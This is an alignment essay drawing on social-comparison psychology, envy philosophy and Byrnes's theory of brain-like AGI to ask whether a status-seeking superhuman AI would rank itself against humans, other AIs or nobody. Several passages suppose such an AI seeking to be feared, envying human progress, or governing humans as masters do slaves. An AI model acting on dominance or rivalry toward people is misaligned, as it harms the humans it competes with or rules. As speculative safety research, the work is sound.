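# Whom a superhuman AI would measure its status against: humans, other AIs, or nobody

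## What does it mean to measure status against a reference group?

Social status is a person's standing in the eyes of other people, and it varies from group to group. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), a review of psychological research, gives the example of a woman who has high status at her workplace and low status in her family. Status varies partly because groups value different things. Athletic ability earns much more respect in a sports team, where it wins games, than among engineers, whose problems it does not solve. How the woman feels about her standing therefore depends on which people she has in mind when she judges herself. Social scientists call those people her reference group.

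Any agent that cares about rank needs a reference group. Suppose programmers gave a machine the drives that make people seek status, and the machine then surpassed people at everything. Would it measure itself against humans, other AIs, or nobody? The humans living alongside it would face a different situation in each case. Few authors have addressed the question in this form. Most of the relevant material comes from research on how people compare themselves with one another and from a small body of work on AI with human-like drives.

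### Status, prestige and dominance

People gain standing through prestige or dominance. Prestige is standing that others grant freely because they like or admire someone, while dominance is standing that others yield out of fear. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at Astera who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, illustrates the difference in *Social status part 2/2* with a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander. An employee who hates her boss and obeys only because the boss could fire her is responding to dominance. A rock star has prestige, because his fans want his autograph even though he cannot hurt them.

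Psychologists do not all use the word "status" for both prestige and dominance. Anderson and colleagues reserve it for the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to those who seem able and willing to help them. They exclude dominance because it rests on forced compliance, and they note that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear. Byrnes comes closer in *Social status part 2/2*, where he suggests that people have an innate drive to feel feared as well as a drive to feel liked or admired, each much stronger in some individuals than in others. The wider meaning is more useful for a question about AI, since humans would have at least as much reason to worry about an AI that wanted to be feared as about one that wanted to be admired. Status here therefore means an agent's standing in the eyes of others, whether it comes from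 prestige or dominance.

Byrnes says that in any interaction between two people, one leads more, meaning that her preferences settle what happens, and the other follows more. Status is their tacit shared understanding of how much each can lead, in that setting, without meeting resistance. In his toy model, the two shares of leading must add up to 100%. If Alice and Beth each want 60%, they conflict. They also conflict if Alice wants 90% and Beth wants 20%, and Alice may then find Beth presumptuous even though Beth is asking for little. A competition like this, in which only relative place counts and one side's gain is the other's loss, is a positional contest.

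The person with lower status may or may not mind. In a typical case of dominance, Alice and Beth both want to lead, and Beth gives way because she is afraid of offending Alice. In a typical case of prestige, Beth wants Alice to lead because she admires her. An observer might see Alice make nine out of ten decisions in both cases, but Beth has lost something she wanted only in the first.

### Where the idea of a reference group comes from

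Herbert Hyman coined the term "reference group" while writing his dissertation, published in 1942 as *The Psychology of Status*. He wanted to know how people appraise themselves, so he first interviewed them about whom they compared themselves with. The encyclopedia article *Reference Groups* recounts that he then ran an experiment to find out how particular reference groups changed their self-appraisals. Over half of his subjects compared themselves with particular individuals, in addition to or instead of whole categories of people. A few claimed to compare themselves with no group because they found such comparison ideologically distasteful.

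The concept caught on because it explained cases in which people's feelings did not fit their position. Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues studied American soldiers in the 1940s and found that some of the more advantaged ones felt deprived. They inferred that these men were comparing themselves with others who were even better off. Hyman noted that an old person who never went to college feels no great stigma, since few of his generation went, while a young person without a degree may feel degraded. He added that someone with little schooling in a high occupation probably sees himself differently from someone with much schooling in a lowly one, even though adding education and occupation into a single score would give both men the same number. He also said that professors feel deprived despite high status and comfortable lives, presumably because they compare themselves with "some exotic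 reference group".

From this he concluded that researchers cannot infer a person's reference group from that person's place in society, because people choose among many groups and can think of far more groups than they ever meet. Researchers have to investigate it directly. This rule is hard to apply to a superhuman AI, since none exists to interview. Any claim about its reference group can only be inferred from related evidence, and the strength of the inference depends on how similar that evidence is to the case in question.

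In 1952 the social psychologist Harold Kelley distinguished two functions of a reference group. A person uses a comparative group to judge how well she is doing. She takes norms, attitudes and values from a normative group, whose members need not be people she measures herself against. One group can serve both functions, and a group's norms may even regulate comparison, for example by directing members not to compare themselves with their betters or look down on their inferiors. Hyman complained in 1960 that researchers had taken up the normative function and almost forgotten the comparative one.

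In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes proposes a mechanism to explain why people adopt the norms of one group and ignore those of another. He argues that the brain produces a reward, which he calls Approval Reward, when someone we like or admire feels good about us. Imagined approval works too, so a teenager who wears the right jeans enjoys a little of his friends' approval even when they are elsewhere. On this account, people follow the norms of their friends and idols because they want those particular people to think well of them. Approval requires an audience, and *Reference Groups and Role Models* (Flynn, 2021) lists audience groups as a separate type alongside normative and comparison groups.

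### Rival, audience, bystander

Kelley's distinction can extend from human groups to the positions a human might occupy in an AI's social world. This is an inference, since neither Hyman nor Kelley was writing about machines.

An agent's reference group, in the strict sense, is the set of others against whom it measures its own standing. Some of these are rivals, meaning that the agent feels their gain in standing as its own loss. Others are not rivals, as when a casual runner compares her times with a friend's and is pleased when the friend improves. The agent's audience consists of those whose admiration, fear or contempt it cares about, whether or not it competes with them. A bystander is neither rival nor audience but can still suffer or benefit from what the agent does.

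The people a teenager competes with, the people he wants to impress, and the people his actions affect can be three different groups. *Social drives 2* notes that 13-year-olds tend to see 17-year-olds as awesome and important, and 40-year-olds as embarrassing and irrelevant. Suppose a 13-year-old boy is practising a trick at a skateboard park. His rivals are two boys his age who are trying the same trick, and if one of them lands it first, his afternoon is spoiled. His audience is a group of 17-year-olds watching from a bench. He doesn't expect to outskate them and doesn't mind when they skate well, but a nod from one of them would make his week. A 40-year-old man is also crossing the park. The boy doesn't want to beat him or impress him, and may not have noticed him, but the man is hurt when the boy's board slips away and hits his ankle.

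The adults in the example can also be an audience. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds sometimes ostentatiously violate the norms of 40-year-olds, and a boy who does that wants the adults to see it, which makes them a hostile audience rather than bystanders. Theodore Newcomb, who studied how college students' attitudes changed, used the term "negative reference group" for a group whose norms a person defines himself against. One person can also be both a competitor and an audience. If one of the boys trying the trick is the skater's best friend, the skater may want both to beat him and to have his praise.

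A powerful AI's status drive would affect humans differently depending on whether it saw them as rivals, an audience, or bystanders. If they were rivals, it would mind their successes. If they were its audience, it would have a reason to keep them around and to manage what they think. If they were bystanders, its status drive would not affect how it treated them, and their treatment would depend on whatever else it cared about.

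### The premise: an AI with copied human drives

The AI in question is what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by the same kind of algorithms as the human brain. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it reward. On his view, the human brain also has a reward function, made up of dozens of innate drives that the genome fixes. For example, pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Several of these drives are social. In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would write the reward function and could put in whatever they liked.

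Copying human social drives is an obvious candidate for an AI's reward function. Byrnes imagines a future research group whose working AI pursues its reward with callous indifference to human welfare. The group needs a better reward function, and humans are the one available example of minds that sometimes turn out compassionate, helpful and law-abiding. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too. He also reports that the proposal is easy to explain and appeals broadly, even to people who want AI to advance faster.

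He would copy only some human drives, starting with two. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. He fears that this drive alone would produce an AI that maximised pleasure, for example by strapping everybody to a table on a heroin drip. Approval Reward would counter this, because it leads people to take pride in being honest or considerate and to respect what others actually want. He thinks designers can and should leave out the opposites of these drives, which make it rewarding to see enemies suffer and to provoke them, though he says an AI might need a little spite for its empathy to work properly. He sees no use in AI for the drive to feel feared, and he lists status-seeking, along with teenage angst and bloodlust, among the human traits that nobody should want in an AGI.

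Byrnes, who has studied the idea of a status-seeking AI most closely, would leave that drive out, but there are two reasons to consider such an AI anyway. First, somebody else may write the code. Byrnes expects most of the people building brain-like AGI to be dismissive of extinction risk, and a team in a hurry could copy more than he advises. Second, his own theory suggests that the desire for prestige may be hard to leave out. He once treated the wish to feel liked and admired as a separate innate drive, but *Social drives 2* concludes that it is one effect of Approval Reward. If so, a programmer couldn't delete it separately, and an AI given Approval Reward to make it honest and helpful may also get some appetite for prestige. The wish to be feared, in his account, probably has its own brain circuit, so a designer could simply omit it. The theory is unproven, and it postulates groups of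 neurons that, as he acknowledges, nobody has yet identified.

### Three answers, and two questions about each

An AI with such drives might take humans as its reference group, because its drives would have come from humans, who rank themselves against one another, and its builders would probably have trained it among humans and on human approval. It might instead rank itself against other AIs, since only their abilities would come near its own. Psychologists since Leon Festinger in the 1950s have held that people prefer to compare themselves with others of similar ability. In that case, the AI might still want humans to recognize its status, or humans might have no part in the competition.

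A superhuman AI might also rank itself against nobody. Some of Hyman's subjects said they never compared themselves with anyone, though their self-reports may have been wrong. An AI could also lack anybody to compare itself with. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes mostly has in mind a singleton, a single superintelligence with no other agent of comparable power. But in the same scenario, other groups build their own brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, possibly within months, so the first system could have peers for a while, or at least the prospect of them.

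A person's reference group can change how he treats those outside it. According to an ethnographic report that *Reference Groups* cites, the Amba of East Africa worked for Europeans at a much lower price than they asked of employers from a neighbouring tribe. They explained that Europeans stood on so much higher a social plane that comparison was "out of the question", and that a little more European wealth made no difference to the Amba's own relative standing. The Amba were the poorer party, however, and it is not obvious that a superhuman AI would treat those it considered beneath comparison as favourably.

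## How do people settle whom they compare themselves with?

European wealth did not trouble the Amba, because they thought Europeans were too far above them to compare themselves with. Philosophers writing about envy described this pattern long before social scientists studied it. Envy is pain at another person's good fortune, and feeling it requires comparing oneself with that person, so one way to find out whom people compare themselves with is to ask whom they envy.

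### Envy of those who are near

Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* that people envy their equals in birth, relationship, age, disposition, distinction or wealth, and those near them in time, place, age or reputation. He thought they compete with people who want the same things, as one potter competes with another, but not with the dead, people at the far end of the known world, or those they consider far above or below them.

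Aristotle also distinguished envy from emulation, which is pain at seeing people like ourselves enjoy good things that we lack but could acquire. Someone who feels emulation tries to get those things for himself, while an envious person tries to stop his neighbour from having them. Being in someone's reference group is much more dangerous if that person is envious.

Francis Bacon wrote in *Essays Civil and Moral* that where there is no comparison there is no envy, and so only kings envy kings. He thought relatives, colleagues and people who grew up together were especially likely to envy an equal who rose, because his success felt like a reproach and often came to mind. But he noticed that high rank does not always end comparison. Men of noble birth envy newcomers who are rising, since the distance between them has changed. The emperor Hadrian, who had no equal in power, deeply envied poets,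 painters and craftsmen in the arts where he hoped to excel. Bacon explained that anyone who wants to excel in too many things will always find somebody better at one of them. That explanation would not apply to a machine that was better than every human at everything it cared about.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued in *Of Malice and Envy*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that people judge their own happiness by comparison, so another person's good fortune makes theirs look smaller. He observed that people feel more envy toward those close to their own standing than toward those far above them. A common soldier envies his sergeant or corporal more than his general, and writers close to an eminent author's standing are more jealous of him than hacks are. Hume explained that a comparison affects us only if the mind passes easily from one thing to the other. Resemblance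 and proximity make that easy, while a great disproportion "cuts off the relation".

Hume thought people compare themselves with others of similar merit only if they also have something else in common. A poet seldom envies a philosopher, or a poet of another kind, nation or age. A horse looks small beside a larger breed of horse but not beside a mountain. Hume used the same principle to explain why the losing side in a civil war would rather call in a foreign enemy than submit to its fellow citizens. It has less in common with foreigners, so their superiority is easier to bear.

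If an AI's comparisons worked as Hume described, it would have two reasons to leave humans out, since they would be far below it and different in kind. But Hume also described two situations in which people do compare themselves with those far below them. Masters take double pleasure in their authority when they compare their condition with that of their slaves, and the relation between them makes this comparison natural. People also want their inferiors to stay well below them, and feel pain when an inferior gains ground. An AI that governed humans directly might therefore compare itself with them as masters do with slaves, and an AI that had ignored humans might start comparing itself with them if they began to catch up. Both possibilities are extrapolations, since Hume had only human masters in mind.

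John Rawls relied on the same tendency in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked whether the inequalities his principles permit would arouse destructive envy. He thought they probably would not, partly because people tend to compare themselves with members of their own or similar groups. A society with many associations therefore divides into what he called noncomparing groups, and people pay less attention to the differences between these groups. Rawls considered this plausible but did not test it. He also assumed that citizens would treat one another as equals in public life, and AIs and humans might not do so.

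### Festinger's theory of social comparison

The American psychologist Leon Festinger turned such observations into testable hypotheses. In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), he started from the premise that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. They prefer an objective test if one is available. A woman can find out whether she can lift a heavy box by trying, but to find out whether she is a good violinist, she has to listen to other violinists.

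Festinger proposed that people are less inclined to compare themselves with someone the more that person's ability differs from their own. A beginner at chess does not measure himself against grandmasters, because losing to one would not show how good he is for a beginner. According to *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989), Festinger reasoned that comparison with someone of similar ability gives a more precise and stable evaluation.

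He also proposed that people more readily stop comparing themselves with those far above or below them when those people seem different in ways that fit the gap. Suppose an office worker who runs at weekends loses a race badly to a stranger. He has a reason to disregard the result if he learns that the stranger is a professional athlete, but the defeat is harder to dismiss if the stranger is a colleague who trains as little as he does.

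Festinger added that people have "a unidirectional drive upward" for abilities, meaning that they want to keep getting better, but not for opinions. Noba's *Social Comparison*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of professional athletes, who compare their performance with that of other professionals far more than with that of amateurs. Together, the hypotheses suggest that people mostly compare themselves with others who are about as good as they are, or a little better.

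Festinger's theory suggests that an agent far above everyone around it would learn almost nothing about its own performance by comparing itself with humans, and it could easily explain the gap by the fact that it was built differently. Its drive to improve would not lead it to compare itself with humans either. It could use objective tests, or compare itself with other AIs of similar ability or with its own earlier performance. This is an inference from the theory, and Festinger was writing about people, who can nearly always find somebody roughly like themselves.

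In 1977 George Goethals and John Darley revised Festinger's idea of similarity, arguing that people look for others who resemble them on attributes related to the performance in question. In *Agency and Communion in Social Comparisons* (2014), Kenneth Locke gives the example of a student who wants to assess her mathematical aptitude. She learns more from comparing herself with someone who has the same number of years of education than with someone who has more or fewer. For an AI, the related attributes might be its computing power, its training data and the time it had for a task. Another AI with similar resources would then be a more informative comparison than any human, even if the two AIs performed quite differently.

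Festinger's theory concerns how people find out how good they are, but someone who already knows she is the best may still want others to acknowledge it. Locke argues that later research has moved away from Festinger on this point. People often care about where they stand relative to others, especially those with whom they have a meaningful connection, even when the comparison doesn't help them assess themselves objectively. Someone competing for a job wants to know whether she is better than the other candidates as well as whether she can do the work. A superhuman AI could therefore learn nothing from comparing itself with humans and still care about outranking them, if its designers had copied the human drive for status as well as the drive for accurate self-knowledge.

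### Promotions, neighbours and salaries

The classic field evidence comes from Stouffer's *The American Soldier* (1949). His team asked men in the Military Police and the Air Corps about their chances of promotion. Promotion was much faster in the Air Corps, but its men were more critical of the promotion system. Stouffer suggested that unpromoted men in the Air Corps saw many comrades who had been promoted, while unpromoted military policemen saw that most of their comrades were in the same position.

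The explanation fits what Aristotle and Hume said about envy, but Stouffer's team came up with it after seeing the results and had not asked the men whom they compared themselves with. The Air Corps men might instead have been disappointed because rapid promotion led them to expect more, regardless of who else was promoted.

The economist Erzo Luttmer looked for the same effect among neighbours in a 2005 study. According to the World Database of Happiness, in its *Correlational findings*, he used interviews with 8,944 Americans living as couples, whom researchers followed between 1987 and 1994. He estimated average earnings in each person's area of about 100,000 people from the industries and occupations of its residents. People were less happy where others earned more, with a coefficient of −0.21 on the logarithm of local earnings, and several checks gave similar results. But few people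 know more than a tiny fraction of 100,000 neighbours, so it is hard to tell whom the respondents were comparing themselves with.

*Where the streets have no name*, another American study, found no such effect in census and tax data for zip codes and larger areas. People with higher incomes were happier, but once the researchers controlled for a person's own income, the incomes of others in the area made no difference to that person's well-being. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked members of a survey panel how strongly they compared their incomes with those of various groups. People were much more likely to compare themselves with family, friends, coworkers and people their own age than with people on the same street, in the same town, in the country or in the world. Self-reports can miss comparisons that people don't notice or would rather not admit. The two studies conflict,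 so it remains unsettled whether living near someone is enough to make that person's income matter.

An experiment on salaries gives clearer evidence, because the researchers randomly varied what people knew. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a newspaper, set up a website where anyone could look up the pay of any California state employee. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random subset of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees at those campuses about their use of the site, their job satisfaction and whether they intended to look for another job.

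They started with a simple model of how a colleague's pay might matter:

S = u(w) + v(w − m)

Here S is a worker's job satisfaction, w is her own pay, and m is the pay level of her reference group. The function u gives her satisfaction from her own pay, and v gives her feelings about how that pay compares with m. Suppose she earns $50,000 and assumes that her colleagues earn the same. The comparison adds nothing, since v(0) is zero. If the website tells her that they earn $60,000, her satisfaction changes by v(−10,000), which is a loss if she cares about relative pay. If she didn't, she might take her colleagues' higher pay as good news, because it would suggest that her own pay was likely to rise.

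The results favoured the first reaction. Workers who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those above the median did not become more satisfied. The effects were strongest in the lowest quarter of each group, and a worker's rank mattered more than the size of the gap in pay. But only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, so those who replied may have differed from the rest.

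Card and colleagues chose the reference group themselves, comparing faculty with other faculty in their department and staff with other staff there. They had some evidence for this choice. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 20% to nearly 50%, and four-fifths of the new users said they had looked up colleagues in their own department, though they could have looked up any state employee.

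The better-paid workers learned that they were ahead and reported no gain in satisfaction. If an AI at the top of a ranking reacted the same way, it would get little pleasure from confirming that it outperformed humans, although it might still object to losing its place.

### Rivalry near the top

Rank also affects how fiercely people compete. In *Ranks and Rivals* (2006), Stephen Garcia, Avishalom Tor and Richard Gonzalez asked participants to imagine competing at various positions in a ranking. Participants near the top (for example, second against third) were less willing than those in the middle of a long list (for example, 202nd against 203rd) to accept an arrangement that made both sides better off but let the other side get ahead. The rivals were one place apart in both cases, so the difference came from how close they were to first place.

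Garcia and Tor reported in 2009 that the number of competitors also affects how hard people compete. In one experiment, participants took a short, easy quiz as fast as they could, and the fastest fifth would win a small prize. Some believed they were competing against 10 people and others against 100. Those who thought they faced 10 finished faster, although the chance of winning was the same. Garcia and Tor attributed this to social comparison, which is easier and more engaging with a few identifiable competitors than with a crowd.

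A handful of leading AIs would meet both conditions because they would be few and all near the top, while the billions of humans spread far down the ranking would meet neither. The analogy is loose, because participants responded to imagined rankings or small prizes, and none competed with a different kind of entity. But the findings suggest why a few nearly equal AIs could be intense rivals even if their designers did not intend it.

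### Choosing a comparison and reacting to one

The studies of pay and rivalry mostly measured how people react to a comparison. Psychologists have also let people choose whom to compare themselves with, typically by giving them a test score and asking whose score they would like to see. *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) combined the results of both kinds of study.

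When participants could choose only between someone better and someone worse, they strongly preferred the better person, as long as nothing had threatened their self-esteem. When researchers also offered someone at the participant's own level, the preferences became less clear. These results support Festinger's drive upward more clearly than his claim about similarity. They also give little guidance about an agent with nobody above it, which could not choose someone better, as participants most often did.

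People usually reacted with contrast, rating themselves lower after comparing themselves with someone better and higher after a comparison with someone worse. When researchers varied how participants stood relative to someone else, the estimated effects ranged from −0.75 to −0.65 for ratings of their ability and from −0.83 to −0.65 for mood, where a minus sign indicates contrast. These effects are substantial for psychology.

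In the laboratory studies that had a control group, which made no comparison, comparing oneself with someone better had about as large an effect as comparing oneself with someone worse. In the salary experiment, however, people who learned that they were ahead felt no better. The laboratory studies may not settle the matter, because few of them had a control group, as Gerber and colleagues note. Pay may also be a special case if well-paid workers think they deserve their pay.

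Contrast also occurred, though more weakly, when researchers prompted participants to think about how they differed from the other person, with estimates between −0.44 and −0.27. This can be reconciled with Hume and Festinger's view that differences weaken comparison, because the researchers had already chosen the target. A person who would never have thought of comparing herself with a film star may still feel plain when asked to. Differences may therefore do more to keep people from starting a comparison than to protect them from its effects once it has started.

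### Comparisons with people nobody would choose

People don't always choose whom they compare themselves with. *Unraveling Social Comparison in Mental Health*, a review of health research, distinguishes information about others that people seek from information they merely encounter. Locke notes that people often compare themselves automatically with those they meet, and sometimes consider only afterwards whether the comparison was appropriate. In his surveys of everyday life, comparisons with one particular person were over twice as common as comparisons with people in general, and were especially common when the two people had a close or emotional relationship.

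People could thus compare themselves with someone they see often, even if the theory of self-evaluation would leave that person out of their reference group. A brilliant scientist might compare herself with her brother, who left school at 16, because she sees him every week and their parents have always ranked them. The theory doesn't explain this comparison, but Bacon's remarks about relatives do. An AI that spent most of its time among humans might also compare itself with them if its designers had copied the human tendency to compare automatically.

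In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Wills proposed that people whose self-esteem is under threat seek comfort by comparing themselves with others who are worse off. If a status-seeking AI behaved the same way, it might respond to losing to a rival by comparing itself with the humans below it to restore its sense of standing.

The evidence for the idea is weaker than its popularity suggests. Gerber and colleagues found no evidence that people mainly chose to compare themselves with someone worse off, even when they were under threat. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* suggests a way to reconcile the findings, based largely on people with cancer. Patients tended to judge their own condition against that of less fortunate patients, which can be comforting, but they sought information from and contact with patients who were doing better. An AI might similarly think of humans when it wanted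 reassurance and otherwise give its attention to other AIs.

If distance ends comparison, people should rarely compare themselves with distant elites, yet mass media let them do so. Still, a 1983 experiment that Locke describes is consistent with the theory. Female students felt less attractive after looking at pictures of very attractive women, but not if they believed the women were professional models. They seem to have treated models as a separate group.

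Social media appears to weaken this protection. PsyPost's *Upward comparison on social media harms body image* reports on a meta-analysis of 48 experiments with 7,679 participants, aged about 22 on average. People who saw others doing better than themselves on social media were more likely to feel worse than to feel inspired. One plausible reason is that an edited photograph on social media looks like a picture of an ordinary person, so viewers do not discount it as they would an advertisement. Researchers assigned the participants to see these images, so the experiments measured how people react to idealized strangers, not how often they would choose to compare themselves with them.

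### Which factors matter most

The idea that people compare themselves with others like them has the broadest support. The evidence includes surveys of everyday comparison, people's preferences for particular targets, and their tendency to dismiss those they put in another class. Similarity matters even when it has no bearing on ability. Locke cites a 1982 experiment in which students chose to compare their scores on a reasoning test with those of students about as physically attractive as they were. Festinger's account, in which people choose similar others because they learn more from them, cannot explain that choice. If an AI copied human instincts, those instincts might therefore respond to a shared body or history as well as to equal skill.

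There is good evidence that closeness in rank causes rivalry, especially near the top, though much of that evidence comes from imagined situations. It is less certain that a large gap ends comparison altogether, because researchers have seldom studied people who are far better than everyone they know.

There is strong evidence that people compare themselves with those they have contact with, but the separate effect of contact is hard to measure because people mostly meet others like themselves. Colleagues in the same department, for example, see each other daily, do similar work and compete for the same raises. Research on neighbours separates contact from these other factors a little better, but its findings conflict.

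Another person's success is relevant when it bears on something one wants for oneself. Relevance explains cases that the other factors do not. Hadrian, for example, envied painters despite their much lower rank because he wanted to excel at painting. Researchers have tested relevance less directly than the others, partly because people usually share aims with those who are near and similar to them.

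These factors seldom conflict in human societies. A superhuman AI living among humans would have constant contact with beings far less able than it and different in kind, and experiments on how people compare themselves with one another cannot show which factor would then matter most. People's reactions to machines that outperform them are closer to that situation.

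## How would copied human instincts pick out a peer?

The triggers for an AI's copied instincts would determine whether contact, likeness or equal ability mattered most to it. Psychologists can usually ignore what triggers these instincts because their subjects compare themselves with other humans. If the copied instincts responded only to a human face and voice, the AI might crave human admiration and be indifferent to another AI as capable as itself. If they responded to anything that converses and pursues goals, other AIs could matter to it as much as humans do, or more.

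Choosing between these possibilities takes a theory of the mechanism, and Byrnes proposed one in 2024 in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He has revised it several times, most recently in a 2026 preprint of the same name, still subtitled "a sketch". It is one researcher's hypothesis. He considers it "rock-solid" in his own mind that people have innate detectors that respond to other people, and learned predictors that extend the response to people who are absent. He feels "pretty good" about his account of how attention guides this learning and how the brain reads another person's feelings. He calls the specific instincts he builds from these parts, including those that make people seek status through others' admiration or fear, much more speculative and oversimplified at best.

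### Detecting another person

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that the genome specifies. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out random and learns everything a person knows. The innate part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the drives that make up the brain's reward function.

Innate social instincts have to respond to concepts that a person learns. Suppose Jun tells a woman that Xiu finds her cute. She would react quite differently if the admirer were Fang, but the genome cannot have specified which pattern of activity in her cortex would come to represent Xiu. Her innate circuits must somehow respond to the right patterns, although none are labelled. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would face it too, because they would write the reward function but the AGI would form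 its own concepts.

Byrnes's solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem, which he thinks react to simple patterns of shape and motion, such as a spider's skittering. They therefore also react to centipedes and harmless spiders, and miss a venomous spider that sits still and looks odd. He argues that nearly all animals have similar innate circuits for recognizing conspecifics, or members of their own species. Human detectors respond to faces, gait, voices and soft touch, while those of mice also respond to smell.

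All these detectors trigger one common signal. Byrnes first called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, and the revised text of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls it the "social attention reflex". He infers that such detectors exist from the fact that animals mate with, fight, raise and huddle with their own kind but do not treat other things that way. His *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) also argues that rodent studies have clearly established that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can orchestrate innate social reactions. Byrnes does not know where the common signal arises in humans, but he guesses that it comes from a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests starting from the brain's face detector and studying each place it sends output to, one by one.

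### Extending the signal to people who are absent

People react to others who are absent, just as a man becomes nervous when someone tells him there is a spider behind him. Byrnes explains both reactions by a learned predictor, which uses whatever the person is perceiving or thinking to predict whether an innate reaction is about to occur. The predictor adjusts each time it is wrong. The word "spider", cobwebs and a certain corner of the basement all come to predict alarm, and the prediction can itself set off the alarm. Thinking about an absent friend can set off the conspecific signal in the same way.

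The predictor has to learn at the right moments. If a woman is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, she should not become afraid of the singer. Byrnes proposes that the spider grabs her attention first, so she is thinking about it when the learning happens. He also suggests that some predictors stop learning while a person is only imagining or remembering. Otherwise, thinking about spiders when none was present would gradually teach her that such thoughts predict nothing.

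In a discussion Byrnes published, someone objected that the learning would still be too indiscriminate. If a spider drops onto an exercise bike in a dark basement, the theory seems to predict a lasting fear of exercise bikes. Byrnes agreed that people would learn something like this, but too weakly to notice. One incident is slight evidence against the bike, the basement and the lighting, and people would fear bikes in general only after spiders appeared on several bikes in several places. Later encounters with spider-free bikes would erase or override that evidence.

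His reply was not about AIs, but it suggests how an AGI might come to treat other AIs as peers, or stop doing so. Suppose an AGI has innate detectors only for human faces and voices. From dealing with humans, it would learn that conversation, jokes and disagreement tend to accompany the conspecific signal. Another AI that conversed and joked could then set off the signal too. But if the AGI then dealt with thousands of AIs that had no face or voice, the association might fade, as it does with harmless bikes. The result would depend on the AGI's experience and on when its predictors were learning.

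### Reading the other person's feelings

Byrnes thinks that once the signal fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Suppose a man is talking to his colleague Zoe. For a fraction of a second, his concepts of stress and pleasure need not match his own state, so they settle on whatever best fits Zoe, whom he is attending to. If she looks strained, his concept of stress becomes active. A predictor that learned from his own stress then responds, and his innate circuits receive the information that Zoe is stressed.

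A person can pick up Zoe's feeling while having a different one of his own. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, he tenses when she approaches, even when she is in an excellent mood. Byrnes therefore proposes at least two predictors of stress, one that learns which situations are stressful for that person and one that can pick up Zoe's stress.

On Byrnes's account, the innate circuits can use only feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, they can't use that fact, because the genome provides no category for saxophones. Presumably they have no direct access to her skill at playing it either. They could respond to ability only indirectly, through the feelings it arouses in oneself and others, whereas Festinger thought people choose whom to compare themselves with largely by ability. An AI would therefore not count as a peer just because it was equally brilliant.

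A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggested that people read feelings directly from faces, through innate responses to expressions too brief to notice. An AI without a face would then be unreadable. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also found it implausible that people could react strongly to fleeting expressions many times a day for years without noticing. He thinks people learn from their own experience that pleasure goes with smiling, then use that association to read other people's smiles. Words or actions could replace the smile if the observer had learned to link them to a feeling. But blind people hear voices and feel touch, so their case does not show how these instincts would develop in a mind that knew others only through text.

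The same commenter doubted that thinking "she is happy" has enough in common with being happy for the mechanism to work. If the two overlapped that much, people could presumably cheer themselves up all day by imagining that others were happy. Byrnes answered that people cannot think whatever they like, so someone who knows that Sally is miserable cannot simply believe that she is happy, although they may sometimes talk themselves into it. Byrnes withheld part of his reasoning because he did not want to discuss the details of brain algorithms in public.

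An AGI would need some equivalent of the human ability to recognize others' emotions. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving it human-like emotions so that it could learn to recognize them in others. He currently leans toward letting it observe people and form its own concepts of their emotions, for programmers to find and label. Under the first approach, an AGI might find it easiest to read others whose emotions resembled its own, including copies of itself. That would be a reason for copied instincts to pick out AIs as peers, even with detectors that favour humans.

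### Friend or enemy, and how much it matters

Someone who knows that Zoe is pleased may or may not welcome it, so Byrnes adds an innate setting that runs from friend to enemy. When the setting is positive, the other person's pleasure is rewarding and her distress is unpleasant. When it is negative, these reactions reverse, and an extremely negative setting prompts physical attack.

Many things could move the setting, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know them all. He suggests that people drift toward treating someone as a friend if good things happen around her, such as her giving them food when they are hungry. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only if they were on friendly terms with them. But he concedes that the rats may just have liked the sound of a contented squeak, in which case the experiment would not support the circuit he proposes. He also found no evidence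 on whether rats go out of their way to hurt rats they hate.

Byrnes thinks that one group of neurons represents friends, another represents enemies, and each suppresses the other. If so, nobody could feel friendship and enmity toward the same person at the same instant. A reader of *Social drives 1*, Byrnes's 2025 post developing the theory, pointed out that people often admire their rivals and pity their enemies. He cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not. Byrnes replied that people switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they are attending to. For example, a speaker can be appalled by Genghis Khan's massacres and impressed by his leadership in the same sentence.

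Physiological arousal, here meaning a brief surge of alertness on noticing someone, then scales the reaction up or down according to how much seems to be at stake. A woman may feel equally friendly toward her neighbour and her boss, but the boss's mood affects her more. Byrnes thinks some triggers of arousal are innate, such as eye contact or the sight of a tall person, who might win a fight. Others are learned, such as knowing that someone can change the course of one's life.

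Depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and whether she is thinking about the agent, Byrnes distinguishes four kinds of reward:

| The agent sees the other as | The other's feelings in general | The other's feelings about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: her happiness is pleasant and her suffering unpleasant | Approval Reward: her good opinion is pleasant and her bad opinion unpleasant |
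| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: her suffering is pleasant | Provocation Reward: annoying her is pleasant |

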